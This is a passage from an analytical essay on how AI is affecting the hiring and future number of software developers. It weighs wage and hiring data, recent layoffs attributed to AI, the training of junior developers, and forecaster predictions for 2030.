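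The ADP sample may also exaggerate the national gap for young workers. Between 2022 and 2024, that gap was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in a large government survey. The two sources agree much better in professional, information and financial services, which employ many developers, with gaps of 23 and 21 points.

The evidence suggests that AI has reduced the hiring of young developers, probably since about 2024, and that interest rates and over-hiring caused much of the earlier fall. A forecaster should not attribute all of the 19% gap, or all of Crane and Soto's 3 points a year, to AI.

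### Who will train the next senior developers

Junior developers traditionally learn by doing routine work, such as fixing small bugs, while more experienced colleagues correct them. AI took over this work first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can write down and teach, while making experience more valuable. If so, every firm has a reason to hire experienced developers and leave the training of beginners to other firms.

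The damage would take time to appear. Suppose a developer's career lasts 35 years and firms hire 20% fewer beginners for five years. The profession then loses the equivalent of one year's intake out of 35, or about 3% of its members. But among people with up to five years' experience, the shortage is 20%, and it moves up through the profession as they age. If AI can do senior work by the time this group reaches that level, the shortage will not matter much. If AI still needs experienced supervisors, firms may regret not having trained more of them.

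If poor job prospects put students off computer science, employment figures will become harder to interpret. The number of young developers could then fall both because firms offer fewer jobs and because fewer people have trained for them. Starting salaries can help to separate the two causes, since a shortage of jobs should lower them and a shortage of applicants should raise them. For a while after ChatGPT's release, young developers' pay in the ADP data grew somewhat faster than older developers' pay. This may have been due to a shortage of applicants, or firms may have stopped hiring their lowest-paid beginners, which would have raised the average among those who remained.

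Alenezi concludes from a review of 48 studies that universities can no longer treat writing correct code as the main sign of competence, and should teach students to write specifications, check AI's output and direct agents. This is sensible preparation for an AI that passes QA when given a good specification, but it is less useful if the AI also writes the specification.

### Rapid replacement or slow reorganisation

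People who expect AI to replace programmers rapidly can accept most of the evidence so far. The employment figures cover years in which AI could not deliver whole applications that reliably passed a customer's QA, so they are weak evidence of what will happen once it can. If AI surpasses the best human researchers within the next few years, as the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect unless somebody substantially slows development, the hours that software still requires from people could shrink very quickly, and elastic demand would no longer protect jobs. Established firms might be slow to reorganise, but new ones could organise around AI from the start. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite recent evidence that start-ups built around AI have leaner and more senior staffs.

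Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and call the technology transformative. However, they think changes in people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects more than capability will. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on work that a machine can verify and on open-ended work, and a developer's job includes both.

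Recent layoffs mostly support their side. Narayanan and Kapoor examined several that the press or the companies had linked to AI. The payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026 and credited AI, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap cited AI when it laid off about 1,000 people in April, but an activist investor had already demanded savings. New York State asks companies to tick a box if AI contributed to a mass layoff. By late May, only one company had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 workers.

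The New York figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company may prefer not to tell the state that it has replaced people with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that layoff figures would also miss the effect if AI mainly reduces hiring. Still, mass replacement of developers would very likely show up in the employment statistics, and there is no sign of it there.

The view that organisations are the main constraint therefore explains 2022 to 2026 better, but nobody has yet observed a labour market in which AI routinely passes QA. If that view is right, then in the first few years after AI reaches that point, firms should keep hiring developers to specify, check and take responsibility for its work, and output should rise much faster than employment falls. If capability is the main constraint, firms that adopt the AI should stop hiring developers almost at once, including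 experienced ones.

### How quickly the number of developers could change

A firm that wants fewer developers may still avoid layoffs, which cost money and lose people who know the code. If 10% of its developers leave each year and it replaces none of them, it needs about three years to reach the 26% reduction in the worked example (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). If it replaces half, it needs about six. If AI passes QA at the end of 2028 and adoption takes another year, this reduction would arrive between late 2032 and late 2035. In 2030, employed developers might notice little change even as graduates found almost nobody hiring.

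The delay would be shorter if the firm dismissed programmers, or if customers stopped ordering from it because they could build the software themselves. It could be longer in industries such as banking or medicine, where a firm may have to satisfy a regulator before it changes how it develops software.

Forecasters have made a few direct predictions. Metaculus' *What will be the global number of full time programmers working* (2024) collects forecasts of the number of programmers in 2030 as a percentage of the number in 2024. In February 2025, the median forecast was 91.5%, with a 25% chance of less than 57%, a 25% chance of more than 122%, and a 10% chance of more than 150%. Only 16 people had answered, and coding agents were not yet in wide use, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

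The width of the range is more informative, because the range runs from a severe contraction to healthy growth. If AI does all coding and testing, the simple formula gives a level of 91.5% at an elasticity of about 0.85, and 122% at about 1.3. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but a modest disagreement about demand is enough to produce most of the upper half of their range.

The answer will also depend on who counts as a programmer in 2030. Someone who spends the day writing specifications, directing agents and reviewing their work might call themselves a software engineer, an analyst or a tester. If statisticians classify most of these people under other occupations, the official number of programmers could fall sharply even if just as many people make software for a living.
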